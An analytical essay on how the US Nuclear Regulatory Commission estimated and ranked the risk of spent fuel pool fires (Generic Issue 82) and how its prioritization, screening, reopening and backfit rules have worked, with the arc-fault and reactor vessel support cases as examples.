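This means that a pool would start to heat up about once in 27 reactor-years. That is not yet an accident, because the water would take more than two days to boil and at least two more to fall to the top of the fuel. In that time the operators could use the reactor's residual heat removal system, which can both cool and refill the pool, or add water through the plant's condensate system or a fire hose. The staff put the chances that these would fail at 1.5, 5 and 5 percent:

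3.7 × 10⁻² × 0.015 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year

The figure for the hose was based entirely on judgement. A flow of 60 gallons a minute would be enough, and four days should be plenty of time to find a hose. But the staff pointed out that someone would have to work beside 385,000 gallons of boiling, possibly contaminated water at the top of a ten-storey building.

The next group of accidents drains the pool but leaves the building largely intact. A cooling pipe might break, at most once in 1,000 reactor-years, and siphon the water out. This would uncover the fuel only if the valves that prevent siphoning failed (8 percent), the operators did not isolate the pipe (1 percent, again a judgement) and the residual heat removal system was out of action (1.5 percent), which gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year. A crane might also drop a heavy fuel cask, or a fragment of a broken turbine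 might hit the pool. WASH-1400 put the frequencies of these accidents at 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.1 × 10⁻⁷. The staff gave the backup system a 10 percent chance of failing to refill the pool, so together they contribute 6.6 × 10⁻⁸. The total for the group is 7.8 × 10⁻⁸.

The most serious accidents both drain the pool and open it to the atmosphere. WASH-1400 put the frequency of a tornado throwing an object into the pool at less than 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the staff multiplied this limit by a 5 percent chance that the backup would fail, giving 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. For an earthquake that breaches the pool, they used 10⁻⁵. They assumed a 90 percent chance that the leak would be slow enough for workers to connect the backup system and keep up with it, and a 90 percent chance that the system would survive the earthquake. The chance of failure is therefore 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent:

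10⁻⁵ × 0.19 = 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year

Adding the tornado gives 2.15 × 10⁻⁶, which the staff rounded to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶.

Five of the six starting frequencies came from WASH-1400 itself. The staff had therefore changed their view of what happens after a pool loses its water, rather than discovering that pools lose water more often than the 1975 analysts believed.

### The dose and the total

To estimate the harm from each accident, Pacific Northwest Laboratory, an NRC contractor, ran a computer model of a pool with 13 batches of fuel, each a third of a reactor core. The newest batch had been out of the reactor for one week, the next for 18 months, the one after that for three years, and so on. The model used much the same assumptions about population, weather and food as the NRC's standard dose calculation.

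| Accident | Frequency per reactor-year | Public dose, person-rem | Person-rem per reactor-year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 million | 14.1 | 78% |
| Object thrown by a tornado | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.4 million | 1.9 | 10% |
| Siphoning, dropped cask or turbine fragment | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.5 million | 0.5 | 3% |
| Loss of cooling | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 million | 1.5 | 9% |

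The rows add up to 18.0, but the NRC's total is 18.3 because the staff rounded up the combined frequency of earthquakes and tornadoes. Over a 40-year plant life, the NRC's total comes to 732 person-rem per reactor, which the staff reported as about 700.

Loss of cooling accounts for almost two-fifths of the accidents but only 9 percent of the risk, because the building and its filters would hold back much of the release. Even the largest dose is close to the 7.1 million person-rem in the NRC's standard table for a reactor accident with the same type of release. The pool held about four times as much fuel as the core, but most of the pool's fuel had been losing radioactivity for years.

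The table on the NRC's website contains a misprint. It gives the combined frequency of earthquakes and tornadoes as 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, while the text gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. Only the larger figure produces the 16.3 person-rem printed in the same row of the table. The smaller figure would reduce the lifetime total to about 90 person-rem per reactor, low enough to change the issue's rank.

### What the total depends on

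The earthquake accounts for more than three-quarters of the risk, and its frequency was very uncertain. WASH-1400 gave a range from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, depending on the site. The staff used the top of the range and acknowledged that this limited the number of sites the result applied to. At the bottom of the range, the earthquake contributes only 0.14 person-rem per reactor-year and the lifetime total falls to about 160. The NRC's own figure for a site with a low earthquake risk is about 200.

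All the doses also depend on the assumption that the exposed fuel burns and the fire spreads through the whole pool, which the staff said needed more research. If the fire never reached the older fuel, the dose would be smaller, but the number of batches is not enough to calculate how much smaller, because the newest fuel is also the most radioactive. The staff did not calculate this case and in effect gave the spread of fire a probability of 1, based on experiments that had shown it was possible.

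Several other choices raised the estimate. The staff counted a full 40 years of operation, although many plants had already used up part of their licences. They also counted the entire risk as avoidable, but one remedy they considered, putting partitions in the pool, would only have limited how much fuel could burn.

Other omissions lowered the result. The NRC made no separate estimate of damage to property and land around a plant, because it considered the public dose an adequate substitute. This reasoning is less convincing for a pool than for a reactor, since the radioactivity left in old fuel is mostly long-lived and could keep people off their land for a long time. According to the NRC's *Issue 137*, the calculation for Issue 82 also left out one way to drain a pool, the failure of the seal that holds water in the flooded space above the reactor during refuelling. Such a seal failed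 at the Haddam Neck plant in Connecticut. When the agency asked operators to investigate, it learned that 40 reactor units used an inflatable seal, mostly of a similar design to Haddam Neck's.

I would not read the figure of 700 as a forecast for any actual pool.

It is a cautious estimate for a vulnerable type of pool at a site with high earthquake risk, and the NRC noted that the number of plants at risk might be small.

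### How the NRC came to rank issues by formula

The NRC had to weigh the estimate against many others when assigning staff time, and by 1983 it had spent seven years looking for a fair way to compare them. In October 1976 the commissioners asked the staff for a plan to resolve generic issues, including a priority for each task. The staff's first attempts relied mainly on engineering judgement. In 1977 they sorted the issues into four categories, from "significant" to "little or no importance". Early in 1978 they regrouped the issues by type, which didn't show which to do first, and later that year they used rough risk estimates to form four new categories.

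Early in 1979 the NRC staff introduced a points system. An issue earned points for its safety and environmental significance, its effect on licensing, deadline pressure, and whether it concerned existing or future plants. The NRC later called the system a major improvement but still quite subjective. The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 then raised a large number of new issues, and the staff decided that points were too subjective for ranking them.

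The staff replaced the points with an estimate of how much risk a fix would remove and how much it would cost. They sent the commissioners a first version of the method in 1981 and a refined one in 1983, and the commissioners approved it late that year. Issue 82 was therefore among the early issues assessed with the approved method.

The NRC ranked only issues that were not serious enough to need immediate action. For those that were, it normally issued a bulletin or an order. Speed mattered more than precision in the ranking. In one batch of 31 issues from the summer of 1983, Pacific Northwest Laboratory allowed two staff-weeks to analyse each one. NRC specialists then reviewed each analysis before the agency decided the issue's rank.

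### The formula and the four ranks

The rules in the NRC's *A Prioritization of Generic Safety Issues* (1984) are the closest in date to the ranking of Issue 82. The staff calculated a score by dividing the safety benefit by the cost:

S = N × F × T × D / C

As before, N is the number of reactors affected and T is the years they have left to run, here an average. F is the reduction in accident frequency from a fix, in accidents per reactor-year, and D is the public dose from one accident, in person-rem. C is the total cost of developing the fix and installing it at all the plants, in millions of dollars. If an issue involves several accidents, the analyst sums F × D across them. A high score means that the fix has a large safety benefit relative to its cost.

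In 1993 the staff turned the fraction over, so that a low figure became the good one:

R = C / (N × F × T × D)

Here C is in dollars, and R is the price of avoiding one person-rem. The two versions are equivalent, since R is one million divided by S. The web edition of the agency's procedures is missing the fraction bar in this formula, so the formula is unreadable without the printed edition.

The NRC gave two reasons for choosing this formula. The benefit measures the protection of the public, which is the agency's main task. The cost includes what both industry and the agency pay, so it reflects the public's full interest in keeping costs down. Industry would pay most of the cost, so counting only the NRC's own spending would have greatly understated the price of an expensive modification.

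Each issue received one of four ranks:

- HIGH called for a strong effort to resolve the issue as early as practical.
- MEDIUM meant that a worthwhile improvement seemed possible and that the staff should work on it over several years, without delaying HIGH issues.
- LOW meant that there was little or no prospect of an improvement that was both substantial and worthwhile.
- DROP was for issues without merit or with clearly negligible significance.

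The rank depended on a set of risk thresholds as well as the score. The staff first compared the risk with these thresholds, and an issue that exceeded any of them was HIGH whatever the fix cost. Until July 1993, the two dose thresholds were 1,000 person-rem over the remaining life of one reactor and 50,000 person-rem over the remaining lives of all affected reactors. The other two, for the frequency of large core melts, were 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year for one reactor and 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year for all affected reactors. The NRC's web copy of this list gives the first threshold as "11000" and the level below which issues are always DROP as 1 percent of the thresholds. The printed edition gives 1,000 person-rem and 0.1 percent.

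Below the thresholds, the cost of a fix could move an issue by one rank. The table converts the older scores of 3,000, 100 and 10 person-rem per million dollars into dollars per person-rem so readers can compare the two sets of rules.

| Risk as a share of the always-HIGH threshold | Rank if the fix is cheap enough | Rank otherwise | Cheap enough before July 1993 | Cheap enough from July 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
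| Above 100% | HIGH | HIGH | Cost ignored | Cost ignored |
| 10 to 100% | HIGH | MEDIUM | Up to $333 | Below $1,000 |
| 1 to 10% | MEDIUM | LOW | Up to $10,000 | Below $1,000 |
| 0.1 to 1% | LOW | DROP | Up to $100,000 | Below $1,000 |
| Below 0.1% | DROP | DROP | Cost ignored | Cost ignored |

### Why Issue 82 came out MEDIUM

The staff had no particular fix in mind in December 1983. Apart from partitions, they considered reprocessing the fuel after all, or installing sprays that could cool it in a pool that would not hold water. Any new equipment would probably have to withstand an earthquake, so they thought it unlikely to cost less than $1 million per reactor. They treated the NRC's own costs as negligible. The number of reactors then cancels out of the formula, because both the cost and the benefit are per reactor:

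S = 700 / 1 = 700 person-rem per million dollars

R = 1,000,000 / 700 ≈ $1,430 per person-rem

A risk of 700 person-rem is 70 percent of the single-reactor threshold. At that level the issue ranked at least MEDIUM, and it could rank HIGH only if it scored 3,000 or more, which required a fix costing about $233,000 per reactor or less. The staff's rough guess about cost therefore made little difference, since any figure above $233,000 led to the same rank.

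The rank also depended little on whether the risk had been overestimated. With a low earthquake risk, the benefit would fall to 200 person-rem and the cost would rise to $5,000 per person-rem, but the issue would stay MEDIUM because 200 is still above a tenth of the threshold. If a drained pool had only a one-in-seven chance of a fire spreading on the assumed scale, and did no harm otherwise, the total would be about 105 person-rem and the issue would still be MEDIUM.

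It would have taken much less to raise the issue to HIGH. If the fire hose failed 30 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, the total would pass 1,000 person-rem. The total would also pass 1,000 with the 20 extra years that licence renewal later allowed, since 18.3 person-rem a year over 60 years comes to about 1,100.

The number of reactors could have had the same effect. At 700 person-rem each, 72 reactors would exceed the combined threshold of 50,000, and the operators who replied to the NRC's inquiry about refuelling seals had 112 units. But the 700 figure applies only to a vulnerable pool at a site with a high earthquake risk. If units at other sites were at 200 person-rem each, 56 of the 112 would have to be at high-risk sites for the total to pass 50,000. That seems unlikely, because the staff based the 700 figure on the more exposed type of pool and the top of the earthquake range.

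MEDIUM was therefore a reasonable rank given what the staff knew. The strongest argument for HIGH was that nobody had yet shown whether the fire would spread, a question the staff could not settle by arithmetic. The NRC's rules allowed a HIGH rank if uncertainty was unusually large and a pessimistic estimate would exceed the threshold of 1,000. But the 1983 estimate was already pessimistic about the fire and the earthquake, and it still fell below that threshold.

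### What the NRC said about its own method

The NRC described its criteria and estimates as "neither rigorous nor precise". Staff used their judgement to choose numbers for the formula and to decide whether to accept the rank it produced. They knew that most of the risk and cost estimates were very uncertain, but they usually lacked the information to quantify the uncertainty. This was one reason the thresholds for HIGH and LOW were a factor of 100 apart. With only four broad ranks, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two or three often still gives the right rank.

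When a risk was very uncertain, the staff generally chose a fairly high value so that a potentially serious issue would get enough attention. This is sensible for a single issue, but the NRC warned that the sum of the estimates for all issues would probably exceed the total risk of the plants.

Double counting makes this worse. Two issues can involve the same accident, and the estimates then count the benefit of preventing it twice. The problem is greatest for human error, which contributes to almost every accident. The NRC thought the estimated benefits of resolving all the human error issues might add up to twice the total risk from human error.

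The staff could also change a rank for reasons that the formula left out. The rules list many such reasons, and most fall into a few groups:

- A fix might expose workers to radiation during installation, or introduce a new hazard.
- An issue might weaken one of the separate layers of protection at a plant, even if the calculated risk was small.
- Experts might disagree sharply about the issue, or nobody might understand it well enough to propose a solution.
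- A fix might become much more expensive while the agency was deciding.

The argument for these exceptions is that a simple formula based on incomplete data will sometimes give a bad answer, and its users can sometimes tell. If no solution was in sight, for example, the cost was unknown and the score meant little, so the NRC preferred a rank that reflected the seriousness of the problem. A higher rank might lead someone to look for an affordable solution. When in serious doubt, the staff generally assigned the highest rank that the facts could reasonably support.

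Exceptions to the formula can bring back the subjectivity it was supposed to remove. The 1984 rules allowed a rank to be changed because of public concern or special interest from Congress or the commissioners, but the list of reasons in the NRC's *A Prioritization of Generic Safety Issues* (1993) leaves these out. The agency's main safeguard was to publish the assumptions and reasons behind each rank, so readers can still recalculate Issue 82 and find out which assumptions mattered.

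### Higher thresholds after 1993

After about ten years the staff compared the issues' ranks with their outcomes. Of 27 MEDIUM issues the NRC had resolved, only 3 had led to regulatory action, compared with about half of the HIGH issues. Issue 82 itself closed in 1989 without a new requirement. The staff concluded that they had worked on a large number of issues without improving safety. They added that some operators had voluntarily made improvements while an issue was open, although the gains for MEDIUM issues were usually marginal.

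In July 1993 the commissioners approved stricter rules. The threshold at which an issue always ranked HIGH rose tenfold, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and now applied to the reduction in core damage frequency. A single price of $1,000 per person-rem replaced the three older cut-offs, and in September 1995 the commissioners raised it to $2,000. A LOW ranking now removed an issue from further work, apart from a periodic check for new information.

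The NRC did not rank Issue 82 again under these rules, but doing so is a useful test of them. The four types of accident have a combined frequency of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. If a pool fire is treated as equivalent to core damage, this is between 1 and 10 percent of the new threshold, a range in which the choice between MEDIUM and LOW depends on the price per person-rem. At $1,430 per person-rem, the issue would have been LOW until September 1995 and MEDIUM afterwards, even though no pool had changed. At a site with a low earthquake risk, where the price was $5,000, it would have been LOW in both periods. Under the 1993 rules, the staff might therefore have dropped the issue before anyone researched whether the fire would spread, unless they used their power to override the formula.

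Turning the fraction over also created a statistical problem, which the 1993 rules mention. Suppose a $1 million fix is equally likely to have a benefit of 200 or 1,200 person-rem. Dividing the cost by the average benefit of 700 gives $1,430 per person-rem. But the price per person-rem is $5,000 in one case and about $830 in the other, which average about $2,920. The fix therefore falls below the $2,000 line by the first method and above it by the second. The older score did not have this problem when only the benefit was uncertain, because 200 and 1,200 person-rem per million dollars average 700. The NRC advised caution in using the average price when the benefit was very uncertain, as it was for spent fuel pools.

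## Screening an issue, operating in the meantime, and reopening closed issues

In 1999, the NRC replaced priority ranking with a screening that only decides whether an issue enters the program. The agency has revised the process several times since. The version described here is Management Directive 6.4 of January 2015, which cut the number of stages from five to three.

### From a proposal to a requirement

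Anyone, inside or outside the NRC, can propose a generic issue by filling in a form. Most issues come from outside the program, so its staff depend on other people to notice problems. The staff don't normally accept proposals from people who need confidentiality. This is a limitation because an employee who knows that a plant has drifted from its written procedures has good reason to want confidentiality, though the NRC has a separate program for allegations.

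The staff first check for immediate danger. A project manager sends the proposal to the office that regulates the affected facilities. For operating reactors, that office follows LIC-504, its procedure for urgent issues. If it finds an immediate safety concern, the issue leaves the program and the office deals with it directly. If not, the office must explain in writing why the plants can keep running while the program considers the issue.

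The project manager also compares the proposal with seven criteria:

1. The issue affects public health and safety, national security or, through radiation, the environment.
2. It applies to at least two facilities or licence holders.
3. No other NRC program, regulation, policy or guidance already deals with it.
4. A new or revised regulation, policy or guidance document could resolve it.
5. The staff can adequately determine its risk or safety significance in a timely manner, without long-term studies or experiments.
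6. It is well defined, discrete and technical.
7. Resolving it may require a review, analysis or action by licence holders.

An issue has to meet all seven criteria throughout its time in the program. None sets a minimum level of risk, and the staff estimate the issue's risk later. If the proposal appears to pass, a panel of technical experts led by a senior manager examines it in detail. The staff can skip the formal panel for low-risk issues.

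| Stage | Main work | Target time |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Check for immediate danger, then test against the seven criteria | 9 to 18 months |
| Assessment | Estimate the risk, make a limited comparison of costs and benefits, and propose a regulatory action | 1 to 3 years |
| Implementation | Decide on the action, issue any new requirement, and inspect the changes that operators make | 5 to 10 years |

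The targets add up to between 6¾ and 14½ years. Most of that time comes after the NRC concludes that an issue deserves action. For a new rule, the directive allows up to 30 months for the technical basis, 3 for committee review and public comment, 18 to finalise the rule, 48 for operators to comply and 12 for inspection. That is 111 months, or just over nine years. Orders take less time, and so do generic letters, which the NRC sends to many licence holders at once.

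### Operating while the question is open

Plants can therefore run for a decade or more with an open question about their safety. The NRC gives its reason for allowing this in a written justification for ongoing operation, which assesses the risk as acceptable, with no remedial action, for as long as the agency takes to deal with the issue. The 2015 directive added guidance on documenting this justification.

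The regulatory office writes the first justification when it receives the proposal. The staff review it each time the issue moves forward, and the team that hands the issue over for implementation must verify that it is still valid. The program's manager also has a general duty to make sure it stays valid throughout.

This arrangement is sensible, but the scheduled reviews happen only as an issue progresses. An issue stuck in one stage doesn't reach the next review, even though a long delay is itself a reason to check again. The last stage is the longest, so up to ten years can pass after the final handover with no scheduled review, leaving only the manager's general duty to prompt one. Adding reviews at a fixed interval, such as every two years, would solve this with little extra work.

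The case for letting a plant operate while an issue is studied also depends on how long the study takes. At the 1983 estimate of 18.3 person-rem per reactor-year, the expected dose from a vulnerable spent fuel pool would reach about 120 person-rem over 6¾ years and 265 over 14½. The longer period is more than a third of a 40-year licence. A justification that is convincing for two years of study may be much less so for fourteen, even if nothing at the plant has changed.

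The definition also covers only operation without remedial action, so it has no middle category for a plant that is safe enough only with a temporary measure, such as reduced power or extra fire patrols. Such a case would presumably go to the regulatory office for prompt action, and the office could impose the measure outside the program.

### The fifth criterion

The fifth criterion, which excludes issues whose significance only long research could establish, has the largest effect on what the program can study. According to the NRC's history of the program, this exclusion was part of a set of improvements in 2007 meant to make the resolution of issues comprehensive and timely. The practical case for it is that the program exists to decide whether plants need a new requirement, and nobody can schedule that decision if it depends on experiments that may take many years. An issue can also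 stay open so long that being on the list no longer leads anyone to act.

Under the older ranking rules, large uncertainty or a poorly defined problem could raise an issue's rank. An issue could even rank MEDIUM mainly because work on it might reduce the uncertainty. Under the 2015 criteria, however, a poorly defined problem could fail both the fifth test and the sixth, which requires a well-defined issue.

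The 1983 question about fires in spent fuel pools would easily have met most of the criteria, because it concerned public safety at many plants and a new rule could have limited how densely operators stored fuel. But the spread of fire still needed research, so passing screening could have depended on how regulators read the word "adequately". The issue stayed open until 1989, longer than the 4½ years the directive now allows for screening and assessment together, although the time it was open also included the decision on whether to require anything.

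The question would pass if an adequate answer only had to be good enough for the next decision, as the 1983 estimate was good enough to rank the issue. It would probably fail if the staff had to establish how the fire behaved before calling the risk known. The NRC's most recent decision under this criterion suggests the stricter reading.

The main objection to the rule is that it excludes the issues the agency knows least about, some of which may be the most dangerous. The agency cannot tell which ones are dangerous until somebody does the research. The NRC can reply that work on an excluded issue can continue, because managers can transfer it to another part of the research office. But they are not required to, and the program tracks later work only where it considers this appropriate.

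An issue's early exit also has a legal consequence. Companies that apply for approval of a new reactor design must propose technical solutions to the relevant HIGH and MEDIUM issues on the NRC's list. The agency treats any issue that completes screening and assessment as equivalent to HIGH, but this requirement does not cover issues that leave earlier.

### Electrical arcs and aluminium

A high-energy arc fault is a powerful electrical discharge inside heavy equipment such as switchgear. It can burst the metal enclosure and start a fire. Aluminium parts can make it worse because the hot metal oxidises and releases more heat, as zirconium cladding does in a drained fuel pool. The NRC's *Technical Evaluation for Generic Issue*, which drew on international tests of switchgear and of a duct carrying heavy conductors, concluded that existing regulations, guidance and models might underestimate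 the hazard. In August 2017 the agency sent reactor operators a notice titled *High Energy Arcing Faults in Electrical Equipment Containing Aluminum Components*.

The NRC entered the matter in the program as a proposed generic issue, Pre-GI-018. By April 2021 it had passed screening and was being assessed, according to the NRC's *HEAF Pre-Generic Issue Update* (2021). The Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, had found in a survey that every plant had aluminium in some of the susceptible equipment. The staff planned to estimate the added risk with a method that the NRC and the institute were still developing.

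The issue left the program less than five months later. Furstenau (2021), head of the NRC's research office, announced the decision on 31 August in *Closure of Proposed Generic Issue PRE-GI-018*. The review panel had concluded that adequately determining the risk would require long-term research, so the issue no longer met the fifth criterion. The staff still needed a validated computer model of the arc's heat and electricity, the response of the metal enclosure and the chemistry of the oxidising metal.

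The memo also described the research as necessary to "fully and accurately assess" the risk. That is a higher standard than an adequate determination, and few of the estimates in the 1983 pool study would have met it. The closure also shows that the fifth criterion relies on the panel's forecast, at the start, of how long the research will take. In this case, the research turned out to need much longer than the program allowed.

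The NRC's reactor office took over the question under LIC-504, the procedure it also uses to check new proposals for immediate danger. It first considered whether plants needed urgent action and concluded on 5 October 2021 that they remained safe without it. For the rest of the analysis, NRC staff studied reference plants and did no calculations for individual sites. This let them reach an answer with the information available, but the result is less certain for plants whose electrical equipment differs from that of the reference plants.

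The team considered recommending no action but decided against it, partly because arc faults were still happening. The NRC had identified six since 2010 that counted as precursors, meaning events that could have led to a serious accident. The team also thought that sharing its findings on risk, good practice and ways to limit the damage could improve safety. The agency released its recommendations in July 2022, less than a year after the issue left the program.

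This case is the best evidence that the fifth criterion can work as intended, because the reactor office reached a practical judgement about current plants without waiting for a complete physical model. But the program could have used the same method to estimate the risk for reference plants, stated the uncertainty and let the research continue. The case therefore also weakens the argument that the uncertainty made the issue unsuitable for the program.

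### How a closed issue comes back

The NRC has had three main ways to reopen an issue it has set aside. In 1987 the commissioners told the staff to review LOW issues periodically for new information that might change their rank. Issues ranked DROP had no such review. The agency stopped assigning ranks in 1999, so the instruction has not covered newer issues. The 2015 directive sets no date for reconsidering a proposal that has failed screening.

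Licence renewal prompted a wider check, in which the NRC reviewed the issues it had ranked or resolved up to March 1994 to see whether 20 more years of operation would change the result. After that date, staff had to consider the extra years for every issue. This is a good example of a trigger tied to a specific study condition, because the agency knew that the remaining years of operation (T) were about to increase and could review its old decisions together. But the NRC assumed a single renewal, so the check did not cover the years that a second renewal adds.

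The third way is for someone with fresh evidence to submit the form again as a new proposal, which has to pass the seven criteria like any other. This puts the burden on the person who noticed the change, who may not know that the NRC once considered the same question or what it assumed at the time.

### Reactor vessel supports

The history of the reactor vessel support issue shows what reopening can achieve. Steel supports hold the vessel in place. Years of neutron radiation make the steel more brittle by raising its transition temperature, below which it can crack suddenly. If the transition temperature rises above the supports' operating temperature, an earthquake could break them. The vessel could then move and tear the pipes that carry its cooling water.

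The NRC's *Issue 15* records that the staff first ranked this problem LOW in November 1983. Workers installing a fix would have received a radiation dose far greater than the reduction in public risk seemed to justify. The staff kept the LOW rank with the understanding that new data could change it. In April 1988, Oak Ridge National Laboratory published results suggesting that the steel could become brittle much faster than expected. That September, a branch of the NRC's research office asked for a new evaluation.

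The staff counted 78 reactors with potentially vulnerable supports, 64 in operation and 14 under construction. All but one were pressurised-water reactors. Data from two plants suggested that the steel would become vulnerable after 23 years at full power. With an average life of 30 full-power years, a reactor would spend its last 7 at risk.

An earthquake strong enough to matter had an estimated frequency of 7 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Under the old predictions, the supports might have been up to 20 times as strong as necessary. The new data suggested that this margin could disappear, and the staff put the chance of failure in such an earthquake at 50 percent:

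7 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.5 = 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year

Emergency cooling would prevent most of these failures from melting the core. The estimated frequency of core melts at a pressurised-water reactor was 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and the public dose was 41.6 person-rem per reactor-year. Over 7 years, this comes to about 22,400 person-rem for the 77 pressurised-water reactors, and the single boiling-water reactor added 60 person-rem.

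The proposed fix was to keep the steel warm. Eighteen plants would need electric heaters, at about $320,000 each to install, and 46 could limit the cooling around the supports, for about $56,000 each. With running costs and the NRC's own work, the total was $29.4 million, or about $1,300 for each person-rem avoided. The fix would expose workers to about 7,000 person-rem, which was still a serious drawback but was now less than a third of the expected benefit to the public.

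The issue would have ranked MEDIUM on public dose and cost alone. The expected dose per reactor was about 290 person-rem, well below the threshold of 1,000 that applied at the time. But the core-melt frequency was three times the limit of 10⁻⁵, so the issue ranked HIGH regardless of cost. The two measures gave different ranks because about 70 percent of the estimated core melts fell into a category that released very little radiation.

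The NRC told its commissioners in June 1989 that the problem did not appear to pose an immediate threat. Further research then undermined the alarming data. The brittleness at Oak Ridge may have reflected the particular mix of neutron energies in the laboratory's research reactor, and a corrected estimate of the change by the end of a plant's life was a third to a quarter of the original. Engineers also calculated that if one of four supports broke, the other three could hold the vessel even in a severe earthquake. If all four broke, the short pipes between the vessel and the surrounding wall could carry its weight.

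In May 1996 the NRC closed the issue without a new requirement, and it found that 20 more years of operation would not change the result. It has since asked the industry to re-examine the steel supports in plants that want to run for 80 years. There is a similar question about the concrete structures around the vessel. An assessment for the NRC of how concrete ages in long-term operation ranked radiation damage to these structures as the highest research priority, mainly because there was too little data.

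The rank of Issue 15 therefore rose on evidence that later turned out to be misleading. Reopening it was still justified, because in 1988 the staff had good reason to think the old estimate was wrong, and nobody could have known the new one was too high without doing a full evaluation. That evaluation took more than seven and a half years from the time it was requested, much of it spent on research into neutron energies and the strength of the structure. Under the fifth criterion as the NRC applied it in 2021, the issue might well have left the program before anyone found the answer.

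### What an empty list means

The NRC processed about 836 issues between 1983 and 1999, or roughly 50 a year. Pre-GI-018, the last active issue, left the program in 2021. The NRC's *Generic Issue Management Control System Report* for April to October of that year listed no active issues and noted that the program would not track the remaining work on arc faults. The NRC also told Congress that there were no generic issues from April to September 2025, and its web page *Generic Issues in Regulatory Office Implementation* was still empty in August 2026.

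The two periods are not directly comparable. The early total included a large backlog of items from the 1970s and the many that followed the Three Mile Island accident. The term "generic issue" has also changed meaning. Before 2015, a proposal became a generic issue at the end of screening, but since then it has become one only at the end of the assessment stage. A report of no generic issues could therefore be accurate while a proposal was still in its first few years of study.

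The list may be empty because the NRC has solved its shared safety problems or deals with them elsewhere. The third criterion is meant to send issues to any other program that can handle them. A similar shift has emptied a list before. Congress created the category of "unresolved safety issue" in 1977, but the NRC has not designated one since December 1981 because it has handled new concerns as generic issues instead. The agency has also developed quicker procedures for problems of very low safety significance, but these procedures mostly concern individual plants, so they do not explain why the list has no serious issues that affect many plants.

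The other explanation is that the entry criteria are too narrow. Pre-GI-018 offers some support for this, because it affected every plant and was removed while important questions about its risk were still open. A rule that removes such issues will shorten the list even if the number of unanswered safety questions stays the same. The rule may also discourage proposals, since an engineer who expects an issue to need years of research has little reason to fill in the form.

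Both explanations fit the arc-fault case, because the NRC dealt with the issue elsewhere and the criteria removed it from the list that the public and Congress can most easily follow. The case shows that an empty list is poor evidence that no shared safety questions remain, though one case is too few to tell which explanation accounts for most of the decline.

A better test would be to follow the issues that left the program. The NRC's online dashboard lists recently closed issues and proposals that failed screening, so an outside reviewer could start there and find out whether another office took each one over, what it concluded and whether anyone is still doing the research. The first explanation would be much more convincing if most of them ended with a documented decision. If many were transferred for further study with no later result, the NRC would have good reason to relax the fifth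 criterion or to keep tracking the issues it excludes.

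## Deciding whether the new risk justifies a new requirement

When the estimated risk of an operating reactor changes, the NRC has to decide whether the new figure justifies a backfit, a new requirement imposed on a facility it has already approved. It considered a backfit for spent fuel pools in 1989 and 2014, and both times it let operators keep storing fuel densely, although the later research suggested that a single bad fire could force millions of people from their homes.

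### The backfit test

The test for reactors is in a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.109. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting* defines a backfit as a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new or amended rule, or from a new staff interpretation of an existing one. The NRC then works through up to three questions:

1. Does the plant need the change to protect the public adequately, or to comply with requirements that already apply to it? If so, the NRC can impose the change without a cost analysis. If adequate protection depends on it, the NRC must impose it.
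2. If not, would the change substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security?
3. If it would, does the added protection justify the direct and indirect costs at that facility?

The rule gives no number for adequate protection, and it lets the NRC redefine what level counts as adequate. How the agency classifies a change can therefore matter more than any later calculation. If adequate protection requires the change, the NRC can consider cost only when choosing among ways to achieve that protection. Otherwise, it might reject the same change as too expensive.

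The NRC must document its reasons for skipping the cost analysis, and outsiders can challenge them. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the agency proposed requiring operators to be able to assess radiation doses from several sources at once. A commenter said the NRC had not shown that this was necessary for adequate protection, and so had to do a full backfit analysis. The NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment* records that the agency removed the proposed requirement.

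For changes that need a backfit analysis, the NRC staff consider the reduction in public risk, the radiation dose to workers, the cost of installation and downtime, and any hazard from making the plant more complicated. They also consider whether plants of different types and ages would benefit equally. The backfit rule forbids the NRC to withhold a licensing action while the analysis is pending.

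Because the second and third questions are separate, a change can be well worth its cost and still fail. For example, the NRC can't require a $1,000 repair that prevents $10,000 of expected harm under this test unless the gain in safety is substantial. This stops regulators from piling up small requirements that are each worthwhile but together become a burden. It also makes the result depend heavily on how the agency measures a substantial gain.

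### Closing Issue 82 in 1989

After ranking the pool issue MEDIUM in 1983, the NRC paid for research on the two largest uncertainties, the earthquake and the spread of fire. Brookhaven National Lab's *Severe accidents in spent fuel pools in support of generic safety* (1987) examined what would happen if two older pools drained completely, including whether burning cladding would ignite older fuel. The researchers estimated that going back to low-density racks would cut the risk of fire by a factor of five, partly because air could cool widely spaced fuel sooner after it left the reactor. They cautioned that the uncertainties were large.

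Another study for the NRC estimated how often an earthquake would break a pool. The answer was 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ per year at Vermont Yankee, a boiling-water reactor, and 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ at H. B. Robinson, a pressurised-water reactor. In most of these failures the structure gave way and the water drained suddenly. The 1983 estimate had assumed that nine leaks in ten would be slow enough for workers to keep up with. With the Vermont Yankee figure, the 1983 calculation gives a much higher earthquake risk:

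6.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 7.4 million ≈ 50 person-rem per reactor-year

Over 40 years, this comes to nearly 2,000 person-rem, twice the threshold at which an issue always ranked HIGH. But before requiring a change, the agency still had to show that the change would pass the backfit test.

In April 1989 the NRC's *Regulatory analysis for the resolution of Generic Issue 82* concluded that dense storage did not warrant a new requirement. The National Academies' review *Expedited Transfer of Spent Fuel from Pools to Dry Casks* (2016) reports that NRC staff assumed accidents damaged a pool about 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per reactor-year, close to the Robinson figure, and accepted Brookhaven's factor of five. The staff still found that replacing the racks and moving older fuel out of the pools would cost substantially more than the avoided radiation dose was worth.

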